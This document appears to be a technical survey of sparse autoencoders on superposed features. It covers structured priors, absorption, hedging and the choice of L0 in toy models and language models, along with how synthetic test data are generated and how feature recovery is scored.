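# Structured priors in sparse autoencoders and their validation on toy models of superposed features

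## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and what a prior is

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It breaks each snapshot of that activity into a few parts, in the hope that each part stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a dog's ear. The standard version favors using few parts but has no rule about which parts belong together. A structured prior adds the expectation that parts occur in groups, hierarchies or correlated sets. Nobody knows the true parts of a real network's activity, so researchers often test such priors first on toy models, which are small artificial systems whose true parts the experimenter chose.

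Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called an activation. The activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in this space. When the property is present, the activation shifts along that direction.

### More features than dimensions

A space of a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that kept its features perpendicular could represent only as many features as it has dimensions. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up some of whatever is active along the directions that overlap with it.

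Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a model small enough to watch this happen. Its input x is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so S measures how sparse the features are. A matrix W squeezes the list into a layer h with fewer dimensions, and the transpose of the same matrix rebuilds it:

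h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. The bias b is a learned constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, with errors on important features weighted more heavily.

When the features are dense, meaning rarely zero, a model trained with five features and two dimensions represents the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

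In a regular pentagon of unit-length feature directions, each direction has an inner product of about 0.31 with its two neighbours and about −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is active, at full strength, its readout is 1, its neighbours' readouts are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero. A negative bias can remove the 0.31s as well, although it lowers feature 1's readout by the same amount. When several features are active at once, their interference adds up, so this arrangement needs sparse features.

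The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features share a single dimension in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Reading x₁ as ReLU(h) and x₂ as ReLU(−h) gives an error only when both features are 1, which happens with probability p². This readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear readout explains half, regardless of p.

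The p² in that calculation comes from multiplying two probabilities, which assumes that the features fire independently. If the two features always fired together, they would cancel on every input and leave h at zero, so neither could be recovered. How much error superposition causes therefore depends on how features occur together as well as on how rare they are.

It is an open question how much of this picture carries over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues thought the neat geometry was probably partly a peculiarity of their toy model, and said it was very unclear what to generalise from it.

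### The sparse autoencoder

Recovering feature values from a layer's activations is a well-studied problem when W is known. Shi and colleagues review a classical result from compressed sensing that applies when at most k of d features are active. Under suitable conditions on the directions, a sparse solver recovers the feature values exactly from a layer whose width is on the order of k log(d/k). In a real network, W and its number of columns are unknown, so the directions must also be estimated from the activations.

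A sparse autoencoder attempts both jobs at once. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a code z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(Uh + b₁)

ĥ = Dz + b₂

Each entry of z is a latent, and there are usually many more latents than dimensions in h. The columns of D, one direction per latent, form the dictionary. U, D and the two biases are learned, and σ is a function that sets many latents to zero. Training minimises

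‖h − ĥ‖² + λR(z)

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, R is a penalty on codes that are not sparse, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The usual measure of the outcome is L0, the average number of latents active on an input. If all goes well, each column of D lines up with one true feature. Nothing in the loss asks for that directly.

Four sparsity rules recur in the literature. The oldest in this setting is the L1 penalty, where σ is ReLU and R is the sum of the latents' absolute values. For a single latent whose unit direction matches an activation of strength a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. The penalty sets weak readings to zero, as intended, but it also makes strong ones too small by λ/2, which is called shrinkage.

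TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest latents on each input, so L0 is set directly instead of indirectly through λ. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch, so inputs use K latents on average, but a complicated input may use more and a simple one fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. It penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of how large their values are.

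A sparse autoencoder might learn a dictionary that rebuilds activations well without matching the true features. The early evidence that it could find them came from a toy experiment, which Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported in a 2022 post for the AI company Conjecture. They drew random feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and mixed a few at a time into artificial activations. They then trained an L1 autoencoder on the activations alone. To their slight surprise, the columns of D came close to the planted directions. This held over nearly a tenfold range of penalty strengths, which they called a "Goldilocks zone", and for dictionaries from one to eight times as large as the true set.

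When the sparsity penalty in that experiment was too weak, the autoencoder could still reconstruct the data well while missing the true directions. Low reconstruction error was therefore not evidence of recovery, and the sparsity assumption was needed to find the true directions. The toy data included random correlations between features but no hierarchies. Flat sparsity (any rule that treats all latents alike and as independent of one another) can therefore work despite some dependence between features.

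When the three turned to a small language model, the results looked different enough from the toy ones that the researchers called for more experiments before drawing conclusions. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, credit the toy result with inspiring later work that found interpretable latents in Pythia-70M, a small public language model. However, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a null result on synthetic data. It accepts that sparse coding can recover superposed features in principle, and presents the null result as a measure of how far practice falls short.

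### The prior inside the penalty

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution over the unknowns, fixed before looking at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the likelihood, the probability of the data given the unknowns, to get the posterior. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation picks the most probable value under the posterior. The L1 autoencoder's loss can be rewritten as a MAP problem.

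Hold the dictionary fixed, leave out the bias, and suppose that an activation is a combination of dictionary directions plus Gaussian noise of variance σ² (here the usual symbol for a variance, unrelated to the function σ above). Then, up to a constant,

−log p(h | z) = ‖h − Dz‖² / 2σ²

Suppose also that each latent follows a Laplace distribution, a sharp peak at zero with exponential tails on both sides, independently of every other latent. The prior is then a product with one factor per latent, p(z) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(−ν|zᵢ|), and its negative logarithm is a sum:

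−log p(z) = ν Σᵢ|zᵢ|

The most probable code minimises the total of the two expressions. Multiplying through by 2σ² gives

‖h − Dz‖² + 2σ²ν Σᵢ|zᵢ|

This is squared error plus an L1 penalty, with λ = 2σ²ν. If the codes cannot be negative, as after a ReLU, an exponential prior replaces the Laplace prior and the algebra is the same. *Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010) already interprets a general penalty as a prior. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) proves the version relevant to autoencoders, that any penalty R corresponds to a prior proportional to exp(−λR(z)).

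The ordinary method therefore already assumes that latents are independent. Its penalty is a sum over latents, which corresponds to a prior probability that is a product over latents, and variables whose joint probability is such a product are independent. Under this prior, a latent for "golden retriever" is no more likely to fire when a latent for "dog" fires than when one for tax law does. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of synthetic tests, starts from the opposite premise that features in real networks are rarely independent, because concepts that occur together in data tend to fire together.

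The other sparsity rules also carry no information about which latents tend to be active together. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) derives the prior for each. For TopK, every set of K latents is equally likely. For JumpReLU and BatchTopK, the number of active latents can vary, but all sets of a given size are equally likely. TopK does not make latents strictly independent, because each active latent takes one of the K places, but the dependence is small and the same for every pair. With K = 32 and 16,384 latents, learning that one latent is active lowers another's chance of being active from 0.195% to 0.189%.

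Lubana and colleagues mainly object to a different independence assumption, the one between successive words of a text. The loss sums over inputs as well as latents, so under the implied prior the code for one word carries no information about the code for the next. Mencattini and colleagues raise the same objection for neighbouring patches of an image. A method can drop one of these assumptions and still make the other.

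The MAP reading holds only for a fixed dictionary, but an autoencoder learns its dictionary and codes together. Without a constraint, training could double every column of D and halve every latent, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction. Holding the columns to unit length, as Conjecture's autoencoder did, prevents this. The reading also requires the best z for each activation. An autoencoder has to produce z in one pass through its encoder, which is called amortised inference. Its loss can therefore exceed the lowest attainable loss, and Mencattini and colleagues, following earlier work, call the difference the amortisation gap.

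The Laplace distribution is also not a very good way to express the belief that most features are absent. *Learning and Inference in Sparse Coding Models with Langevin Dynamics* (2022) points out that it expresses sparsity only weakly. A random draw from it is practically never exactly zero. L1 solutions contain zeros because |z| has a sharp corner at zero and MAP inference keeps only the most probable code. A prior that gives exactly zero a positive probability would be closer to the belief, but MAP inference fails with it because the density at zero is infinite, which makes the most probable code all zeros whatever the data. A count penalty like JumpReLU's is a prior only in a slightly loose sense.

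### Where structure can enter

Work on structured priors uses the word "prior" even more loosely, for almost any built-in expectation about which latents go together. Such expectations can enter through the penalty on the codes (equivalently, their probability distribution), the objective that trains the dictionary, or the procedure that turns an activation into a code. Only the penalty gives a prior in the strict Bayesian sense, and only if it depends on the code alone and exp(−λR(z)) has a finite total, so that it defines a probability distribution. The others are inductive biases, meaning features of a method's design that favour some solutions over others. The difference matters for testing because one can sample from a strict prior to see what kind of data it implies, whereas it usually takes experiments to find out which solutions an inductive bias favours.

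The penalty route replaces the sum over separate latents with a term that ties latents together. For example, a tree-structured penalty can heavily penalise a specific latent unless a more general one is also active. Mencattini and colleagues give a clear example of the strict kind, though their prior links image patches. They split each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part, and define a prior under which neighbouring patches tend to agree in the smooth part and contrast in the local part. The negative logarithm of this prior gives the loss, whose main new term grows with the squared difference between neighbouring smooth codes.

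On synthetic data with known dictionaries, the resulting autoencoder beat the standard ones in 288 of 300 settings. However, the synthetic data were generated from the same mixture of smooth and local parts that the prior assumes. The result is therefore good evidence that the prior helps when it matches the data, but weaker evidence that it helps on data whose structure is unknown. On activations from a real vision model, the autoencoder's features reportedly matched concepts better, though it reconstructed the activations somewhat less accurately.

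Matryoshka sparse autoencoders encourage structure through the training objective. They nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and require each to reconstruct the activation h using only its own latents. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes the aim as pushing coarse features into some groups of latents and finer ones into others. This is an expectation about structure, but it is hard to call it a prior in the strict sense, because the added terms are reconstruction errors, which contain h, and a prior on z may not depend on the data. Lubana and colleagues leave the encoder out of their priors for the same reason.

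The encoding procedure carries assumptions even when nobody intended them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the usual one-layer encoder relies on dictionary directions being nearly perpendicular, which limits its ability to extract correlated features. It proposes using matching pursuit instead, an older algorithm that selects one latent at a time. The encoder picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. A second latent that overlaps with the first is then chosen only if it helps explain the remainder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the same procedure to look for hierarchies, and its bias toward them comes from the order of the steps rather than from a term in the loss.

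## Why flat sparsity fails when features depend on one another

Suppose a network has a parent feature, "dog", and a child feature, "golden retriever", which is active only when the parent is. Their directions v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when active. A quarter of the dogs are golden retrievers, and these have activation v₁ + v₂. The other dogs have activation v₁. Inputs without a dog have zero activation and add nothing to the loss, so the averages in this example are over dogs only.

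### A wrong dictionary that costs less

The true dictionary, {v₁, v₂}, reconstructs both kinds of activation exactly. An ordinary dog activates one latent at strength 1, and a golden retriever activates two, each at strength 1. The average L1 penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.25.

Now keep v₁ but replace v₂ with u = (v₁ + v₂)/√2, where the √2 keeps the length at 1. A golden retriever's activation is √2 times u, so it takes only one latent:

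| Activation | Share | Code with {v₁, v₂} | L1 | Code with {v₁, u} | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 75% | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| v₁ + v₂ | 25% | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, √2) | 1.41 |
| Average | | | 1.25 | | 1.10 |

The second dictionary also reconstructs every activation exactly, and it has a lower sparsity penalty. Its "dog" latent is inactive on golden retrievers because the second latent's direction already includes the dog direction, an effect called absorption. An ordinary one-layer encoder can produce these codes. The first latent takes the dot product of the activation with v₁ − v₂, which gives 1 for an ordinary dog and 0 for a golden retriever, and the second takes the dot product with √2v₂.

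Training can move gradually from the first dictionary to the second because every small tilt of the child's direction toward v₁ along the way lowers the sparsity penalty. If the child's direction makes an angle θ with v₁, the penalty for a golden retriever is 1 + tan(θ/2) for any θ between 45° and 90°. That is 2 at the true direction (90°) and 1.41 at u (45°).

The wrong dictionary gets a lower penalty because flat sparsity treats features as independent. A flat penalty adds the same amount for an active parent feature, such as "dog", whether or not a child feature, such as "golden retriever", is active. But every golden retriever is a dog, so an active child implies an active parent, and a prior that matched the data would add no penalty for the parent in that case.

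The wrong dictionary stops working if the child can also occur alone. The activation is then v₂ = √2u − v₁, which needs a coefficient of −1 on v₁, and a ReLU latent cannot be negative. The best nonnegative code has a coefficient of 1/√2 on u and reconstructs v₂ as (v₁ + v₂)/2. Its squared error is 1/2, while the true dictionary has no error. If negative codes were allowed, the wrong dictionary could reconstruct v₂ exactly, but the code's L1 norm would be 2.41, compared with 1 for the true dictionary.

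A few child-only inputs don't remove the problem completely. Tilting v₂ slightly toward v₁ reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to the tilt, while the error on child-only inputs grows with the square of the tilt, so a small enough tilt still lowers the total loss.

### Absorption in toy models

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure absorption in *A is for Absorption* and produced it in a controlled comparison. They used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an L1 autoencoder with four latents. When the features fired independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When feature 1 fired only alongside feature 0, still on 5% of inputs, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was active, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of both directions. The latents for the other two features stayed correct. Since only the dependence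 between features 0 and 1 had changed, it most likely caused the failure.

They also prove that the L1 cost falls steadily along a path from the true dictionary to the absorbed one, while reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof allows the child's decoder direction to grow longer than 1, which makes the L1 cost of absorption slightly lower. In the dog example, the cost would fall to 1.00 instead of 1.10. The tilt formula above shows that the conclusion still holds at unit length.

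Absorption was partial when the data was less regular. In a run where the parent's strength varied, its latent still fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, but did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. In another run, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's appearances. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 when the child was present and at 1.00 when the child was absent.

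A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, also showed the same pattern on twelve features with K = 2. Based on the firing rates in that experiment, the true dictionary needs an average of 2.14 latents per input and the absorbed one needs 1.90, so only the absorbed one stays within the allowed average of 2.

### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real network using spelling, which gave them a hierarchy they could check because the word "short" always starts with S. They prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, to give the first letter of a word, and recorded its activations at that word. For reference, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict the letter from the activation. The autoencoders came mostly from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about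 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

In one of these autoencoders, latent 6510 appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S words it detects, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of that word, fired instead. Latent 1085's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

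Setting latent 1085 to zero lowered the model's score for "S", relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the latent's component along that direction.

The researchers measured this with an absorption rate. For each letter, they first found the latent or latents that track it, since some letters have separate latents for upper and lower case. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but on which all those latents were silent. A word counts as absorbed if another latent has the largest effect on the answer, by a margin of at least 1.0, and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The rate is the number of absorbed words divided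 by the number that the probe classified correctly.

They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose as autoencoders became wider or sparser. They also found it in autoencoders they trained on two other small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. They picked the thresholds by hand, but say a fairly wide range of values would work as well. The measured rate is probably too low, because it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, by which point the model has moved the spelling information away from the word itself.

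A bigger limitation is that all of this evidence comes from spelling, where the hierarchy is strict by definition. Hierarchies of meaning may be looser, and the toy runs suggest that absorption would then be partial.

### Hedging when there are too few latents

Wider autoencoders absorb more, but a narrower one can fail in another way, as it does in the dog example with a single latent and no bias.

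Let the latent's direction be a unit vector d. The best code for an activation h is its component along d, and the average squared error is

E‖h‖² − dᵀMd

where E is the average over inputs and M = E[hhᵀ] is the second-moment matrix. Its diagonal holds each feature's average squared strength, and its off-diagonal entry is the average product of the two strengths. In coordinates along v₁ and v₂,

M = [1, 0.25; 0.25, 0.25]

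with a semicolon between the rows. Minimising the error means maximising dᵀMd, and the maximum is at the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue, here about 1.076. That gives d ≈ 0.957v₁ + 0.290v₂. The latent has a cosine of 0.957 with "dog" and contains a good deal of "golden retriever". Its error is 0.174, against 0.25 for a latent that points exactly along v₁.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this failure in *Feature Hedging*. The eigenvector calculation has no sparsity penalty, so reconstruction alone causes the mixing, whereas absorption comes from the pressure for sparsity. In one of their toy runs, the child was active on a fifth of the parent's inputs, and the single latent's child component was about a quarter of its parent component, close to the 0.24 that the calculation predicts. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, because a latent that includes the child fires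 no more often than one that tracks the parent alone.

When the dependence was looser, with the second feature active on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of inputs without it, a strong L1 penalty removed the hedging. When those rates were swapped, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature, and raising the penalty had no effect. Adding a second latent fixed both cases, but in a strict hierarchy it only replaces hedging with absorption.

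Their autoencoder had a bias. When the two features were independent, its latent matched the first feature and the bias accounted for the average of the second. Without a bias, M has a positive off-diagonal entry even for independent features, because they sometimes fire together, so some of the mixing in the dog calculation would occur without any dependence.

In a language model, nobody knows which features an autoencoder is missing, so Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training both the extended version and the original. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose its share of a feature once that feature has its own latent. They defined the hedging degree as how far the old decoder directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, minus the same quantity for random directions.

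On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to stylesheet links in HTML, and the old latent that lost most to it responded to "rel", an attribute used to link stylesheets and other files. This looks like a parent latent losing part of a child feature once the child has its own latent. The measure can't rule out other reasons for old latents to shift toward new ones, but hedging does predict the trend with width.

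Width therefore trades one failure for the other, and nested dictionaries can adjust the balance through the weights on their losses.

### What a wrong L0 does

Allowing too few active latents can cause a similar problem, even when there are enough latents in total. In the dog example, the true dictionary has an L0 of 1.25. If a TopK rule allows only one latent per input, the true dictionary must drop one of the two latents needed for each golden retriever, giving an average error of 0.25. The wrong dictionary, {v₁, u}, still reconstructs every input exactly, so it has the lower error even without an L1 penalty.

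*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this effect in BatchTopK autoencoders. Its smallest toy model had five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was correlated with the other four. The autoencoder recovered every feature when L0 was set to 2. When L0 was set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the first feature, positive or negative according to the sign of the correlation, even though training started from the true dictionary. This mixing did not occur when the correlation was zero.

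A larger model had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. When the autoencoder's L0 was 5, every latent was affected. The trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary, held to the same L0, had 4.88. This undermines the common practice of ranking autoencoders by reconstruction error at a given L0, because the true dictionary would rank below the trained autoencoder. When L0 was 18, the autoencoder also learned mixed directions, but many of its latents remained correct.

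An L0 that started too low was harder to correct than one that started too high. An autoencoder that began at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 still found the right features, but one that began at 2 and moved up to 11 did not fully recover.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for two features and one permitted latent, a mixed dictionary has the lowest error whenever the features sometimes fire together. Independent features also sometimes fire together, so the result seems to conflict with the experiment in which uncorrelated features stayed separate. But the proof omits biases, and its limit of one latent is much tighter than 1.8 out of 2.

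Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations. The two researchers propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, reasoning that latents which mix in the same features will overlap. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. On layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classification performance from a few latents, tested on over 100 tasks, also peaked at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most are too sparse.

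The proxy does not establish 200 as the single correct L0, and the best value probably depends on the feature. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the proxy is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the researchers trust it more for ruling out low values than for finding the best one. In the first-letter experiments by Chanin and colleagues, latents tracked letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the same model and 50 to 100 in the second half, with further differences between letters. The two results are not strictly comparable because the autoencoders were different.

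### Failures that need no dependence

Some failures occur even when features are independent, and a structured prior should not get credit or blame for those. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analysed this case. In their model, independent features x produce an activation h = Wx in superposition. The autoencoder has no bias and no L1 penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. If the overlapping columns of W form opposite pairs or regular polygons, they derive an optimal encoder in closed form. It is Wᵀ, up to the order of the latents and any unused ones, so the code is

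z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

The dictionary is then exactly right, but the activity of the latents can still be wrong. Take three features in two dimensions, where feature 1 has a dimension to itself and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. Strengths of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) give the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2 is the strongest feature, but its latent is only the second most active. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. It comes from features cancelling each other, unlike the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. No encoder could undo it from this activation alone, because strengths of (0.5, 0.2, 0) would produce the same activation.

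In feature vanishing, some latents output zero even though their features are present. For example, when three feature directions lie at 120° to one another, feature strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce the code (0.3, 0, 0). The one-pass encoder is partly responsible, since the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) would reconstruct the activation exactly. But even that code does not match the true strengths, because equal amounts of all three features cancel out.

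Both problems disappear when features are so rare that two are almost never active together. Cui and colleagues prove that the code then recovers x exactly, provided no two feature directions have a positive inner product. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as the features became rarer.

For less sparse data, they propose a reweighted sparse autoencoder (WSAE), which changes the reconstruction loss to

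‖Γ(h − ĥ)‖²

where Γ is a diagonal matrix with one weight for each dimension of the activation. Dimensions with little interference get larger weights. Since the interference is unknown in practice, the method uses the variance of each dimension as a stand-in. On the synthetic data, WSAE estimated the true strengths better than the ordinary loss when features were not very sparse, and rebuilt the activations about equally well.

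The researchers tested WSAE on Pythia-160M, a small public language model. One language model described each latent, and another used the description to predict the latent's activity. WSAE raised the prediction score by 3.8 percentage points on average, with gains in all twelve layers, though three of those gains were 1.8 points or less. The score measures how easy latents are to describe, not feature recovery.

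Reweighting the error does not address absorption. In the dog example, {v₁, v₂} and {v₁, u} both reconstruct every activation exactly, so the weighted error is zero for both, whatever the weights.

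## How toy data are built and how recovery is scored

How researchers build toy data and what they count as a recovered feature both affect whether a structured prior appears to fix absorption or hedging. A careless choice of either can make a poor method look good.

### Trained toys and sampled toys

Some toy models are small trained networks. Elhage and colleagues' model learned its feature directions during training. An experimenter can read these directions off the columns of W, train a sparse autoencoder on h alone, and compare its directions with those columns. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues trained autoencoders on the hidden layer of such a model to estimate how many features it held.

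Other toy models have no network. The experimenter fixes a set of directions, draws the feature strengths at random, multiplies each direction by its strength, and adds the results to get artificial activations. Conjecture's 2022 experiment worked this way, and so do most later tests of sparse autoencoders.

A trained toy tests whether an autoencoder can undo a compression that a network learned. Dependence between features can affect their directions as well as when they fire, since the network may place features that never occur together in opposite directions. The toy also has an output, so one can check whether changing a latent changes the right part of it. But some features may be missing from h. When inputs were dense, the five-feature model left out three features, so no autoencoder could have recovered them from h.

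A sampled toy tests the autoencoder alone, on data that fit its assumptions exactly. *SynthSAEBench* treats this as a minimum standard, because a method that fails when every feature is a direction is unlikely to work on a language model. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because real activations may not fit those assumptions. A sampled toy also has no output for a latent to affect, and its directions are usually unrelated to which features fire together.

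### A generator, step by step

The generator in *SynthSAEBench* has most of the parts that a test of structured priors needs. Suppose there are N features in m dimensions. For each feature, draw m independent Gaussian numbers and scale the resulting vector to length 1:

vᵢ = uᵢ / ‖uᵢ‖, where uᵢ ~ N(0, I)

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. For N features in m dimensions, a feature's largest overlap with any other is roughly proportional to √(ln N / m), so adding dimensions reduces interference much faster than adding features increases it. With the benchmark's 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, this largest overlap averages about 0.15.

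Next, decide which features fire. Give each feature a target rate pᵢ, draw a standard Gaussian number gᵢ for it, and let it fire if gᵢ is above a threshold:

fᵢ = 1 if gᵢ > τᵢ and 0 otherwise, where τᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. If the gᵢ are independent, so are the firings. Drawing the gᵢ from a joint Gaussian with a correlation matrix Σ can make features fire together. This construction, called a Gaussian copula, changes how features depend on one another without changing how often each one fires.

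For example, two features that each fire on 5% of inputs fire together on 0.25% of inputs if they are independent, and on about 1.2% if their Gaussian numbers have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the correlation between the firings is only about 0.2, so the Gaussian correlation overstates how strongly the features depend on each other.

A full correlation matrix for thousands of features would be slow to sample from. *SynthSAEBench* therefore builds each gᵢ from a few random numbers εₖ that all features share, plus noise ηᵢ of its own:

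gᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖεₖ + √δᵢ ηᵢ

The weights Fᵢₖ determine which features tend to fire together, and δᵢ keeps the variance of gᵢ at 1. The older generator at Conjecture also started from correlated Gaussians, but it turned them into probabilities and then drew each firing at random, which adds independent noise and weakens the dependence between features.

Each firing feature then gets a strength:

xᵢ = fᵢ · ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢξᵢ)

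where ξᵢ is another standard Gaussian number, and μᵢ and σᵢ set the feature's typical strength and how much it varies.

To create a hierarchy, go down each tree from the top and set a child's strength to zero wherever its parent's strength is zero. Some siblings should also exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do for a single animal. If several such siblings would fire, keep one at random and set the rest to zero. The generator can also multiply a child's strength by its parent's strength divided by the parent's average, so that a faint "dog" comes with a faint "golden retriever". Finally, add everything up, with an optional constant vector b:

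h = Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ + b

### Keeping dependence apart from rarity

Gating a child feature by its parent makes the child rarer as well as dependent on the parent, so a drop in recovery compared with ungated data could come from either change. Suppose "dog" fires on 20% of inputs and "golden retriever" is meant to fire on 5%. If the generator draws the two independently and then deletes every golden retriever without a dog, "golden retriever" fires on only 1% of inputs, a fifth of the intended rate.

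Dividing the child's rate by the parent's rate solves this. The generator draws the child at 0.05/0.20 = 25%, and gating by the parent reduces that to 5%. In a deeper tree, each feature's rate is divided only by its immediate parent's rate, because the parent has already been corrected to its target rate. No correction can make a child more common than its parent.

Exclusion needs a further correction. Suppose two breeds exclude each other and both have a target of 5%. Given a dog, the generator draws each breed with probability 25%, so it draws both for 6.25% of dogs and deletes one of them. Each breed then appears on only about 4.4% of inputs. *SynthSAEBench* compensates by multiplying a child's rate by one plus the expected number of competing siblings, a factor of 1.25 here. This raises each breed to about 5.3%, slightly above the target, because the exact factor is about 1.17. The correction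 also assumes that siblings are drawn independently, which isn't true once the copula links them. Counting how often each feature fires in the finished data is safer.

Matching the firing rates of the gated and ungated data also matches their true L0, which is the sum of those rates. Any remaining difference in recovery therefore comes from the dependence.

### Reconstruction scores

The simplest scores use only the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Squared error depends on the scale of the data, so researchers usually convert it to explained variance:

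1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an autoencoder can explain most of the variance in its inputs while recovering almost none of the features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as features, with about 20 independently active per input, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of the BatchTopK autoencoder's latents.

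A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features from the same data, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, and the other three methods failed to use it. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its harder limit on the number of active latents. When they spread the firing rates over four orders of magnitude, all four methods explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common, so differences in firing rate can confound a test of hierarchy if they are not corrected for. Since the features were independent, this data had no co-occurrence structure for a prior to exploit.

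### Direction scores

Conjecture's toy experiment scored recovery by mean max cosine similarity. This metric takes the highest cosine similarity between each true feature's direction and any latent's direction, then averages these maxima over all true features. Several features can share the same best latent, so a latent that mixes two features counts toward both.

Thresholded recovery instead counts the features whose highest cosine is above a cutoff, such as the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues used. That cutoff is fairly lenient. A latent at 0.8v₁ + 0.6v₂ has a cosine of exactly 0.8 with feature 1, even though 36% of its squared length comes from feature 2.

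The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) requires a one-to-one match. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, define it for two dictionaries as

MCC = (1/n) max Σ |cos(vᵢ, dⱼ)|

where dⱼ is a latent's direction, n is the size of the smaller dictionary, the sum runs over n matched pairs, and the maximum is over all ways of pairing them. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing.

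The name is confusing because this version contains no correlation coefficient. According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), MCC comes from research on separating mixed signals, where it correlates the activity of learned and true signals across many inputs. That version is a bad fit for testing structured priors because the test data are correlated on purpose. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, proved that it approaches 1 as the true factors become perfectly correlated, even if every learned code mixes all of them.

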